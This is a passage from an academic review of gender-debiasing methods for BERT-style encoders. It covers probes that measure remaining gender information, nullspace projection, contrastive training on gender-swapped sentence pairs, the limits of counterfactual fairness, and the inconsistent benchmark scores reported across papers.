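No such simple rule applies to a retrained encoder. BERT has far more parameters than any of these methods has training sentences, so in principle it could learn to match the training pairs without generalizing. But two test results suggest that training can affect more than the sentences it uses. Co2PT nearly eliminated large differences in similarity ratings on template sentences that it hadn't trained on, although those sentences use "man" and "woman", which are on most word lists. Kenneweg and colleagues found that their training also weakened stereotypes about occupations, which no swap had changed. It is still unclear how much training affects unlisted words.

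### Probing debiased encodings

The standard warning against trusting association tests comes from work on static word vectors. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two debiasing methods, one that subtracts a gender direction and one that collects gender in a single number that the user can drop. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original vectors, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of these words to predict whether each word's original bias was male or female, then tested it on the other 4,000. Its accuracy was 88.88% after subtraction and 96.53% with the other method, compared with more than 98% on the original vectors.

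The bias survives because the methods change how close "nurse" is to "she" but barely change how close it is to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Words with similar stereotypes still form groups, so a classifier can learn to recognize the groups.

Accuracy is a crude measure for a probe, because a powerful probe may reach the same accuracy on two encodings after learning from far fewer examples in one than in the other. Later studies therefore measure how compactly a probe can transmit the gender labels to someone who has the encodings but not the labels. The sender transmits a first block of labels at full cost, one bit each. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to predict the next, and a label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits if the probe gave it probability $p$. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *MultiContrievers*,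 define the score as

$$\text{compression}=\frac{n\log_2 k}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $k$ the number of classes (here two) and $L_{\text{online}}$ the total cost in bits. Suppose there are 1,000 labels. The first 10 cost 10 bits, and the probe then gives each of the others a probability of 97%. The total is about 53.5 bits, and the compression is 18.7. If the encodings said nothing about gender, the total would be at least about 1,000 bits and the compression no more than about 1.

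*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) applied this measure to every layer of several encoders, using the biographies from Bias in Bios. (The paper prints the ratio inverted, but its values only make sense the other way round.) It tested counterfactual data augmentation, extra dropout, projection and adapters, but no contrastive method. The table shows some of its results for the final layer, where compression was highest in the untreated encoders. The last column gives the average code length per label, which is 1 divided by the compression.

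| Encoder and treatment | CrowS-Pairs | ICAT | Compression | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, untreated | 58.02 | 62.02 | 23.47 | 0.043 |
| BERT-base, dropout added after pretraining | 57.25 | 66.45 | 24.63 | 0.041 |
| BERT-large, untreated | 55.34 | 63.99 | 23.08 | 0.043 |
| BERT-large, CDA during pretraining | 53.82 | 70.59 | 11.98 | 0.083 |
| BERT-large, CDA after pretraining | 56.87 | 69.14 | 20.34 | 0.049 |

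Dropout improved both of BERT-base's output scores but made gender slightly easier to extract. The difference is only 0.002 bits per label, so it is better evidence that dropout failed to remove gender than that it added any. CDA during pretraining had by far the largest effect, but each label still took only 0.083 bits to encode afterwards.

The biographies contain "he" and "she", so an encoder that represents pronouns correctly will have high compression even if it isn't biased. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count an encoder as biased if its compression is clearly above that of the same network with random weights, which treats useful gender information as bias. The measure is suitable for testing invariance, though. An encoder invariant to swapping would lose the information in the pronouns, so any remaining compression would have to come from indirect clues.

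*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) shows why gender information left in an encoding can matter later. They trained RoBERTa to classify the biographies by occupation and measured the correlation between the gender gap in true-positive rates and the share of women in each occupation. Discarding examples until both genders were equally common in every occupation lowered this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but compression fell only from 4.12 to 3.57. When they kept the encoder fixed and trained a new final layer, the correlation rose to 0.70. The encodings had kept the gender information, and the original final layer had made less use of it. When they repeated examples from the rarer gender instead of discarding examples, compression rose to 8.52 and the correlation fell slightly to 0.73.

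Ordinary contrastive training makes gender easier to extract. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained 25 versions of BERT as encoders for document search, using passages from the same document as positives and passages from other documents as negatives. Gender compression rose by 9% to 47%, and occupation compression by 19% to 38%. This fits the content and style theorem, because two passages from one biography usually describe a person of the same gender, so gender helps to match them. Gender always differs in a swapped pair, so training on swapped pairs should make gender harder to extract if the critic is cosine similarity.

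We don't know whether it does so in FairFil, MABEL or CCPA, since nobody appears to have published a gender probe of any of them. Cheng et al., He et al. and Li et al. rely on association tests, task accuracy and two-dimensional plots. *Bridging the Fairness Gap*, a debiasing paper from 2025, uses much the same methods and treats the distance between male and female words in such a plot as a sign of remaining bias. A two-dimensional plot can't show whether a probe could recover gender from the full encodings.

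### Removing gender by repeated projection

Other methods aim for independence directly. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the encodings. If $w$ is the classifier's vector of weights, the method replaces each encoding $x$ with

$$x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The result is at right angles to $w$, so the classifier no longer works. The method then trains a new classifier on the altered encodings, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

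Ravfogel and colleagues first tried this on word vectors. Ten rounds reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions based on hand-picked pairs such as "woman" and "man" left it at 80.7%. After 35 rounds it was 49.3%, down from 100%. A small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy, so the vectors were not independent of gender. (Another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, which shows how much the answer depends on the probe.)

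They also point out that a dataset can look free of gender information as a whole even when a classifier can predict gender among nurses alone. For biographies, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation. This changes the aim from independence to independence given the label, though still only for linear classifiers.

With BERT, they used 300 rounds, which can remove up to 300 of the 768 dimensions. The root-mean-square gap fell from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, and accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. That is a large reduction in unfairness, but also a considerable loss of accuracy.

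That many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, based on the average vectors of the two groups, keeps linear classifiers from detecting gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs the neighborhoods of unrelated words less.

Nonlinear information requires a different step. *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict gender and uses its gradient to move each encoding towards the point where the network is undecided. If $p$ is the predicted probability of one gender, the loss is

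$$\tfrac12\big(\log p-\log(1-p)\big)^2$$

For a linear classifier without a constant term, the difference of logarithms is $w\cdot x$, and with a suitable step size the method reduces to the INLP formula above. For a neural network, the direction can vary from one encoding to the next, so the method can follow a curved boundary.

### Contrastive learning with gender labels

Chi and colleagues use contrastive learning to aim for equalized odds. Their positives are ordinary altered copies, made for example by translating a text into another language and back, and they don't swap gender. Let $Z$ and $Z'$ be the encodings of a text and its copy. If the copy's encoding and the label nearly determine the original's encoding, then

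$$I(Z;G\mid Y)\approx I(Z;Z'\mid Y)-I(Z;Z'\mid G,Y)$$

The left side is the information an encoding holds about gender among people with the same occupation label, which should be zero. The right side is the information the two versions share among those people, minus what they still share when the people also have the same gender. Chi and colleagues reduce this difference with two losses.

One pulls together all the texts with the same label, whatever the gender. If it succeeded completely, all nurses would have the same encoding, and nothing in it could separate the men from the women. The other is a form of InfoNCE that uses only negatives of the same gender and occupation:

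$$L_i=-\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z'_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j\neq i,\;g_j=g_i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z'_i$ is the encoding of the altered copy, and the sum covers all other texts and copies with the same gender and label, including that copy. A female nurse's biography has to match its own copy better than it matches those of other female nurses. Recording gender doesn't help, because all the candidates have the same gender. The loss also pushes the encodings of female nurses apart while the first loss holds those of all nurses together, which encourages the encodings of men and women to mix.

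Chi and colleagues tested the method on Bias in Bios and on online comments that may be toxic. Giving the InfoNCE term more weight narrowed the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates but lowered the classifier's F1 score. On the biographies, the best version achieved about the same balance of fairness and performance as INLP and varied less between runs. On the comments, INLP was better at some levels of performance and worse at others. Contrastive learning can therefore target equalized odds, but in these tests it had no clear advantage over projection.

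The method requires the correct occupation and the gender of every person in the training data, though not of the people it later classifies. Training on swapped pairs requires neither, which is an advantage in hiring, where some countries prohibit companies from collecting such data.

Hemamou and Coleman (2022), in *Delivering Fairness in Human Resources AI*, used names instead of gender labels. They trained an occupation classifier with a penalty on the estimated mutual information between its internal encoding of a biography and the person's name, and tried several estimators, including InfoNCE and CLUB. With a moderate penalty, four of the versions reduced the root-mean-square gender gap on Bias in Bios from about 15 percentage points to 10. Unlike the papers on FairFil, MABEL and CCPA, theirs also includes gender probes. Stronger penalties made gender harder to predict but did not remove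 all gender information, and the strongest made most versions of the classifier worse at predicting occupations.

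## What the method assumes about the counterfactual sentence

Training on swapped pairs needs no gender labels, because the encoder learns to ignore whatever differs between a sentence and its swapped copy. If the two also differ in some other way, or if gender matters to the task, the encoder learns to discard information it should keep.

### Four premises

The argument for giving both sentences the same encoding has four premises:

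1. Every gendered word has a counterpart that means the same apart from gender, as "boy" has "girl".
2. Swapping these words changes the gender in a sentence and nothing else.
3. Gender bias enters an encoding only through the listed words.
4. Whatever a program does with the sentence, the right result is the same for both versions.

Cheng and colleagues state the first three assumptions when they describe FairFil, and they call the third a "reasonable assumption". They don't state the fourth, but without it there would be no reason to want identical encodings. The second and fourth together form the consistency assumption, that a swapped sentence differs from the original only in gender and should be treated the same way.

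Avitan and colleagues expect bias to enter through unlisted words too, which would make training on the pairs incomplete but not harmful. If any of the other premises fails, the training signal is wrong.

Requiring both versions to have the same correct result is much stricter for an encoder than for a classifier. A classifier has one task, and a program that screens job applications should treat "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse" alike. But an encoder is meant to serve many tasks. A program that translates the same sentences into Spanish has to choose between "enfermero" and "enfermera", and it can't do so from identical encodings.

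Suppose that for some task, the two versions have different correct answers in a share $q$ of swapped pairs, and that both versions of each pair are equally common. If their encodings are identical, a program must give both versions the same answer. It therefore gets at least one version wrong in each of those pairs, so its overall error rate is at least $q/2$.

### Hard cases

The table shows what a word list would do with some difficult sentences, assuming that it includes pairs such as husband/wife and female/male.

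| Original | Swapped copy | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| She is pregnant | He is pregnant | Uncommon, though some trans men do become pregnant |
| Marie Curie and her husband | Marie Curie and his wife | The name still refers to a woman |
| Women could not vote | Men could not vote | A different claim, and usually a false one |
| The first female president | The first male president | In most countries, this was simply the first president |
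| Alex is non-binary | None | "Non-binary" has no single counterpart |

Giving "She is pregnant" and "He is pregnant" the same encoding would probably do little harm, since "pregnant" already conveys most of what the pronoun does. Giving "She has abdominal pain" and "He has abdominal pain" the same encoding is more serious, even though both are ordinary sentences. A doctor should consider pregnancy as a cause for many women but very few men, so the right treatment differs.

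The sentences about voting and presidents are about gender. An encoder that ignored gender would make a search engine return the same pages for the history of women's suffrage and the history of men's suffrage.

Swapping the name as well would fix the mismatch in the Marie Curie example, but the sentence would no longer be about the physicist. Leaving names unchanged causes a more common problem. "Tom told Julia that he was late" becomes "Tom told Julia that she was late", which makes Julia late instead of Tom. The copy is grammatical and plausible, so nothing in it reveals the error.

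### Two meanings of consistency

The word "consistency" can cause confusion here because it has a different meaning in causal inference. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, uses it in the fairness sense: a classifier's prediction for a person should remain consistent if the person's demographic group changes. If $\hat Y(a)$ is the prediction when the person's gender is $a$, this means

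$$\hat Y(\text{woman})=\hat Y(\text{man})$$

In causal inference, consistency links what would happen to what did happen. Let $Y(a)$ be the outcome a patient would have under treatment $a$. If the patient actually receives $a$, the outcome $Y$ that doctors observe is $Y(a)$:

$$A=a\;\Rightarrow\;Y=Y(a)$$

The causal rule allows two treatments to have different outcomes, as they do when a drug works. A program that rejects every woman and accepts every man satisfies this rule but clearly violates the fairness rule.

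The causal rule suggests a useful check on generated copies. Setting a person's gender to what it already is should leave the text unchanged. Word lists pass this check, but the method of Avitan and colleagues doesn't, because dates and places can change even when the encoding isn't edited.

### Counterfactual fairness

The idea of comparing a person with a counterfactual version of the same person comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They consider a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For a person with features $x$ and gender $a$, and any other gender $a'$, they require

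$$P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}=y\mid X=x,A=a)=P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}=y\mid X=x,A=a)$$

The left side is the probability of decision $y$ for the person as they are, and the right side is the probability of $y$ if the same person's gender were $a'$. Computing the right side requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how each observed feature depends on other features and on unobserved background factors.

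One of their examples is a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they don't drive more aggressively than anyone else. To add some numbers, suppose the preference for red is $X=2A+U$, where $A$ is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and $U$ is aggressiveness. For a member of the group with $X=3$, the calculation has three steps:

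1. Infer the background factor from the evidence: $3=2+U$, so $U=1$.
2. Change $A$ from 1 to 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on $A$: the preference for red would have been 1.

An insurer that set prices in proportion to $X$ would charge this driver three times as much as the same driver outside the group. If it used $X-2A$ instead, the price would be the same in both cases. In this example, the insurer cannot set fair prices if it leaves race out of the data.

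A word swap leaves out the first and third steps. Suppose a biography says that a woman played softball in college. If she had been a man, she might well have played baseball, and counterfactual fairness would require the biography to reflect that. The swap changes "she" to "he" but keeps "softball". It would produce the right counterfactual only if gender influenced nothing in the text except the listed words.

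Summaries of counterfactual fairness often blur this difference. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes a comparison in which all other attributes are equal, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* uses similar wording. That wording fits a word swap better than Kusner and colleagues' definition, which holds constant only what the protected attribute doesn't influence.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on features that gender does not influence. But a biography may contain few such features, since gender can influence a person's sports, college and occupation, and a program for matching people with jobs can hardly ignore occupation. Kusner and colleagues mention variants of the definition that allow some of these influences, but someone has to decide which ones are acceptable.

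*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone also has to decide which counterfactual world to consider. Marie Curie left Warsaw for Paris partly because the university in Warsaw did not admit women, so a male Curie might have stayed. His biography could differ from hers in almost every sentence, or only in the pronouns, depending on how much of history we hold fixed.

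Researchers also disagree about whether causal models add anything to a comparison of groups. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that every counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of decisions in each group, and that any algorithm with demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair by a trivial change. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, disagreed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva points out that causal models can fit the same data but differ in which predictions are counterfactually fair under them. For any predictor with demographic parity, one can therefore construct a causal model that fits the data but under which the predictor is unfair to individuals.

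### Token fairness and invariance

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, proposed a version that doesn't require an explicit causal model. Their classifier rated "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as only 2% likely. Counterfactual token fairness requires the predictions for a text $x$ and every copy $x'$ with swapped identity terms to differ by no more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

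$$|f(x)-f(x')|\leq\epsilon$$

They recognize that not every pair should satisfy this requirement. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier should treat them differently. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

Veitch and colleagues define counterfactual invariance using the text that would have existed under a different attribute value, not an edited copy of the original. If $X(z)$ is the text under value $z$, a function $f$ is counterfactually invariant when $f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$ for all $z$ and $z'$. Their approach requires knowing the causal direction between text and label and why the attribute and label are correlated, but not how gender influences each word.

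We never observe what a text would have been had the attribute been different, so Veitch and colleagues penalize violations of whichever independence condition the causal structure implies, rather than training on pairs. Enforcing the wrong condition can make a model more sensitive to the attribute. In one experiment, the attribute was the sentiment of a product review, and the label was whether the product was clothing. Because the label influences the text, the right condition is independence given the label. When Veitch and colleagues enforced plain independence instead, the model became more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

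| Requirement | What must stay the same | What one must know about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | The decision, if the person's gender had been different | What gender influences, and how |
| Counterfactual token fairness | The prediction, if the listed words change | Which pairs call for the same prediction |
| Counterfactual invariance | The prediction, for the text that would have existed | How the text, the label and the attribute are related |
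| Pairwise invariance | The encoding, if the listed words change | Which pairs call for the same treatment in every later task |

Pairwise invariance is close to token fairness, but it applies to the encoding and therefore to every program that uses it.

### Can gender change on its own?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that the counterfactual question is confused. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but within departments women did about as well as men. Women had applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, represents this with an arrow from sex to admission and a second path from sex to admission through the choice of department. The test for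 direct discrimination is to change an applicant's sex in the model while holding the department fixed.

The method assumes modularity, which means that one can change each causal relationship without disturbing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it a social category, so sex is not a trait that exists by itself and then has social effects. On this view, the expectation that women enter certain fields may be part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, and removing such expectations while keeping "sex" would change what we are talking about. They propose first describing what makes up the category, then debating which ways of acting on it are wrong.

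*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) summarizes the parallel argument about race. On this argument, race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular. But race is socially constructed, so its effects are not modular, and causal models therefore can't represent racial discrimination.

One reply, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann attribute to Pearl and others, is that something can be a cause even if nobody can manipulate it. That would answer the objection that we can't change a person's sex in an experiment, but not the claim that sex has no separate existence.

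*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) drops the modularity assumption instead. It uses backtracking counterfactuals, which keep all causal relationships intact and describe how earlier circumstances would have had to differ for the person to belong to another group. This avoids detaching gender from everything connected with it, but the resulting counterfactual is even less like a copy of a sentence with two or three words changed.

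Garg and colleagues reply that they change words in a text, not the identity of a person. This seems right, since changing "she" to "he" is a well-defined operation, and so is checking how a program responds. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves illustrate an intervention on sex by imagining that every applicant had to write "male" on the form. But the reply also limits what swapped pairs can show. An encoder that passes the test is insensitive to certain words, but programs built on it may still treat women and men unfairly.

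### Human checks of swapped texts

In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) had people check swapped texts to build a test of coreference, not to train an encoder. They collected 2,585 passages from fiction, each with two male names, two female names and a pronoun whose referent the reader has to work out. They made three copies of each passage. One swaps the two male names with each other and the two female names with each other. The other two swap the gendered words and exchange male names with female ones.

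Xie and colleagues consider a copy invalid if it contradicts common knowledge, for example by changing the gender of a historical figure, or if the pronoun now refers to someone in a different role or to nobody in particular. Three annotators marked whom the pronoun referred to in each version. If the majority answer differed among the four versions, Xie and colleagues discarded the whole set.

They kept 1,002 of the 2,585 sets. The 61% they removed included invalid swaps, passages about real people, and sets discarded afterwards to balance the genders. They give no separate figure for invalid swaps. The remaining swaps seem sound, since BERT resolved 61.6% of the pronouns correctly with the original genders and 61.1% with the genders swapped.

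The copies that only swap names within a gender serve as a control. The table shows how often a model was right on one version of a passage and wrong on another. SpanBERT is a variant of BERT trained to predict longer stretches of text.

| Model | Names exchanged within genders | Genders swapped | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 15.97% | 20.76% | 4.79 |
| BERT-large | 10.28% | 12.57% | 2.30 |
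| SpanBERT-base | 11.08% | 13.62% | 2.54 |
| SpanBERT-large | 6.04% | 7.53% | 1.50 |

Swapping gender makes all four models less consistent, but swapping names within a gender causes about 80% as much inconsistency. Changing the name therefore affects these models much more than changing the gender. Swapping names along with pronouns avoids the error with Tom and Julia, but a contrastive loss on such pairs would also train an encoder to ignore who a sentence is about.

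### When one encoding is wrong

The experiments of Garg and colleagues show what happens when a model learns to treat asymmetric pairs alike. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia comments that human raters had labeled as toxic or not. An extra loss term penalized the difference between a classifier's scores for a comment and its swapped copy, before the conversion to probabilities:

$$\lambda\,|g(x)-g(x')|$$

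Garg and colleagues expected most asymmetric pairs to come from toxic comments, since a comment may be toxic only because it attacks a particular group. In one version, they therefore applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments. The table shows the average difference in predicted toxicity between short comments and their swapped copies. "Unlisted terms" are identity terms that they left out of the penalty.

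| Training | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments, unlisted terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Penalty on non-toxic comments, $\lambda=1$ | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| Penalty on all comments, $\lambda=1$ | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.084 |
| Penalty on all comments, $\lambda=5$ | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

Even when the penalty applied only to non-toxic comments, the difference on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the penalty had made the vectors of the identity terms themselves similar. With $\lambda=5$, their average cosine similarity was 0.81, compared with 0.25 without the penalty. A classifier can't easily distinguish "gay" from "straight" in any sentence once the two words have nearly the same vector.

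With the strongest penalty on all comments, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary one had caught. One author judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterpart. The classifier also caught 20 that the ordinary one had missed, none of which had an asymmetric counterpart. Overall performance hardly changed, so measuring it would not have revealed the problem.

### Gender knowledge after debiasing

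Gender knowledge means using gender correctly where the text makes it relevant. *DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) tests this with 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with one gendered word hidden. The rest of the sentence determines the gender in 984 of them. A fair model should prefer neither gender in the other 1,522, where the context leaves it open.

For each sentence, they take the difference between the probabilities of the most likely male word and the most likely female word. The gender-specific score is the average difference where the gender is clear, and the gender-neutral score is 1 minus the average difference where it isn't. The combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low:

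$$\text{GIS}=\frac{2\cdot\text{GSS}\cdot\text{GNS}}{\text{GSS}+\text{GNS}}$$

The table gives the scores for BERT-base, multiplied by 100. ADELE trains small added networks on gender-swapped text.

| Treatment | Gender-specific (GSS) | Gender-neutral (GNS) | Combined (GIS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.02 | 63.91 | 60.82 |
| Orthogonal projection | 59.50 | 60.46 | 59.97 |
| Dropout | 55.17 | 68.59 | 61.15 |
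| ADELE | 34.32 | 80.21 | 48.08 |
| CDA | 34.05 | 86.44 | 48.85 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.91 | 91.80 | 24.16 |

The three methods that made BERT much more neutral also made its preference for one gender much weaker in sentences where the gender was clear. A human annotator achieved a combined score of 93.85, so the two goals don't conflict in principle. CDA weakened BERT's preference between genders, but BERT still usually predicted gendered words. Its first choice was a gendered word in 71% of the gender-specific sentences, compared with 80% before. The gender-specific score measures only how strongly a model prefers one gender, so a model that strongly preferred the wrong one would also score well.

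CDA does a surprising amount of damage, given that a model can learn the correct pronoun from both "The woman said she was tired" and its swapped copy, "The man said he was tired". A likely reason is that many copies are inconsistent. If the list of words to swap omits names, "Tom said he was tired" becomes "Tom said she was tired", and the model learns that names are poor predictors of the pronouns that follow.

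A contrastive loss could do damage even with perfect copies. CDA trains a model on both versions of a sentence without requiring their encodings to match. A contrastive loss with a cosine critic does require this, and the closer the encodings get, the less they reveal about whether the sentence mentions a man or a woman. Zakizadeh and colleagues didn't test any contrastive method, so we don't know how large the effect is in practice. Auto-Debias, which lost the most gender knowledge, uses prompts that exaggerate gender differences, as CCPA does.

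The same conflict appears in larger models. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, compared factual predictions, such as "she" after "The woman is nice, isn't", with stereotyped ones, such as "she" after "The nurse is nice, isn't". In Llama-3.1-8B, they identified the connections the model uses to guess a person's gender from a stereotype. These connections alone reproduced the model's full performance at inferring gender from a pronoun. The model thus seems to use many of the same connections for factual and stereotyped predictions.

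They then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to the stereotyped guesses. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7% to 47.0%, with most of the difference going to neutral words like "person" and "they". But the probability of the correct answer to factual prompts also fell, from 91.5% to 79.9%. Before the change, the model ranked the correct answer first for every factual prompt. Afterwards, it ranked the opposite gender first in 5.5% of cases and a neutral word first in another 5%. A test with only stereotyped prompts would have shown only an improvement. Veloso and Schütze did not test contrastive training either, but their results suggest that it is difficult to suppress stereotypes without losing gender knowledge.

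### Non-binary gender

DiFair, Counter-GAP and GKnow all treat gender as binary and acknowledge this as a limitation. The word lists that the contrastive methods use are also binary. A sentence about someone who uses "they" usually contains no listed word, so it doesn't become part of a swapped pair.

FairFil's loss could accommodate a third, gender-neutral version of each sentence, since the formal description by Cheng and colleagues allows any number of groups and their example for religion has four. Writing that version is harder. "Julia told Tom that she was late" would become "Julia told Tom that they were late", which could mean that Julia was late, or Tom, or both. "Uncle" and "aunt" have no common neutral counterpart, and turning "they" back into "he" or "she" requires knowing whether it refers to one person or several.

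If the pairs leave out non-binary people, the training may not benefit them. In the experiments of Garg and colleagues, the strongest penalty nearly eliminated the difference for listed identity terms but only reduced it from 0.091 to 0.076 for unlisted ones. An encoder could similarly learn to treat "he" and "she" alike but still treat "they" differently.

Checking the pairs by hand doesn't avoid such assumptions. Counter-GAP's instructions to annotators use a man giving birth as an example of something that contradicts common sense. Some trans men give birth, so a filter based on this rule would remove accurate sentences about them.

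### Possible remedies

The most obvious remedy is to discard invalid pairs. With three annotators per copy, checking FairFil's 183,060 training sentences would take about 549,000 judgments, although a current language model could probably make most of them. Discarding invalid pairs would remove errors like the one with Tom and Julia, but it would help less with sentences where gender matters, because the encoder would still learn from all the other pairs that "he" and "she" are interchangeable. Garg and colleagues found this when they left out toxic comments.

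Training may therefore have to actively preserve gender where it matters. Veloso and Schütze list several earlier methods that try to remove stereotypes but keep factual gender, for instance by exempting words that are gendered by definition. This is fairly simple when each word has one vector, because the method can change "nurse" and leave "mother" alone. In a sentence, whether gender should be kept depends on the context and the task. For example, "she" should affect a diagnosis of abdominal pain but not a hiring decision.

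Applying the loss only while training for a particular task, as Co2PT does, makes this easier. The right result then has to be the same for both versions of a sentence only in that task, and someone who knows the task can judge whether it is. But each new task needs its own training and its own judgment about which pairs to use.

Another option is to align similarities instead of positions, as MABEL's alignment loss does. For example, one can require "Women could not vote" to be as close to "Women had no right to vote" as "Men could not vote" is to "Men had no right to vote". The encoder can satisfy this and still distinguish the claim about women from the claim about men. Aligning similarities can also weaken stereotypes. If "The nurse is tired" has to be as close to "The man is tired" as to "The woman is tired", the encoder can no longer associate nurses more closely with women in that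 context, but it can still distinguish men from women.

Aligning similarities still depends on accurate counterparts. "She is his mistress" suggests an affair, but "He is her master" does not, so the first should be closer to "She is having an affair" than the second is to "He is having an affair." The encodings also remain sensitive to gender, so aligning similarities is better suited to reducing stereotyped associations than to hiding gender from a program that makes decisions about people.

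## Whether a changed encoding leads to fairer decisions

A program that sorts biographies or ranks search results can be unfair even if its encoder scores well on SEAT or StereoSet, so contrastive debiasing is most useful when it also improves decisions. On the main test, classifying biographies by occupation, FairFil barely helps, and the gains from MABEL and CCPA are so small that they depend on whose baseline is used. SEAT and StereoSet scores are even less reliable, because different papers report very different scores for the same method.

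### The same methods in different papers

| Score and method | Cheng and colleagues | He and colleagues | Meade and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, untreated BERT | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.620 | 0.621 |
| SEAT, Sent-Debias | 0.256 | – | 0.434 | 0.436 |
| SEAT, INLP | – | – | 0.204 | 0.457 |
| SEAT, CDA | – | – | 0.722 | 0.477 |
| SEAT, FairFil | 0.150 | 0.188 | – | 0.471 |
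| CrowS-Pairs, untreated BERT | – | 57.25 | 57.25 | 57.86 |
| CrowS-Pairs, Sent-Debias | – | – | 52.29 | 42.14 |
| CrowS-Pairs, FairFil | – | 49.03 | – | 62.89 |

The two SEAT baselines probably differ because the papers turn a sentence into a vector in different ways. He and colleagues use the vector for the special marker at the front, after one more layer that squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. Meade and colleagues describe averaging the vectors of all the word pieces when they apply Sent-Debias and INLP. BERT splits "This is he." into six pieces, including two special markers, so the vector for "he" makes up a sixth of that average. Li and colleagues took much of their code from Meade's group, which would explain why their baselines are almost the same.

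If the papers differed only in their baselines, we could compare percentage reductions instead. These agree for Sent-Debias, which lowers BERT's effect by 28% to 30% in all three papers, but not for FairFil, which lowers it by 58% in its own paper and by only 24% in the CCPA paper, where it does slightly worse than Sent-Debias. The re-run by He and colleagues is closer to the original: without the CLUB term they got 0.188, and Cheng and colleagues had reported 0.179. FairFil's result on SEAT therefore seems repeatable with the same set-up, but we don't know whether it holds with other ways of making the sentence vector.

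Li's group used Meade's code for INLP, yet found an average effect more than twice as large. CDA raises the effect in one of the two papers and lowers it in the other, possibly because the training text differs (a tenth of English Wikipedia versus about 10,500 sentences).

Copying numbers between papers can also make a comparison misleading. The CCPA paper lists MABEL's SEAT effect as 0.499 next to 0.621 for BERT, so MABEL appears to reduce bias by a fifth. But the 0.499 comes from the MABEL paper, where BERT's effect is 0.354, and relative to that baseline MABEL made the effect 41% larger.

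FairFil's two CrowS-Pairs scores, one close to the ideal of 50 and the other worse than BERT's, are weak evidence about its bias. In both papers, the filtered model had lost its ability to predict words, with LM scores of 44.85 and 48.78, where guessing gives 50. A slightly higher probability for male or female words can then decide many pairs. He and colleagues trained their version three times, and its CrowS-Pairs score had a standard deviation of 3.43 points, compared with 0.77 for MABEL.

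Sent-Debias is more worrying because its two scores are ten points apart and on opposite sides of 50, even though it leaves BERT's language ability intact. This may be partly because Li's group seem to have used only 159 of the 262 gender pairs.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

Meade and colleagues ran the largest comparison of debiasing methods on these benchmarks. They tested CDA, extra dropout, INLP, Sent-Debias and Self-Debias on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, but no contrastive method. Self-Debias reduced bias most consistently. It uses a prompt to identify words the model is likely to produce in a discriminatory text, then makes those words less likely. This leaves the encodings unchanged, so it doesn't help a program that uses them.

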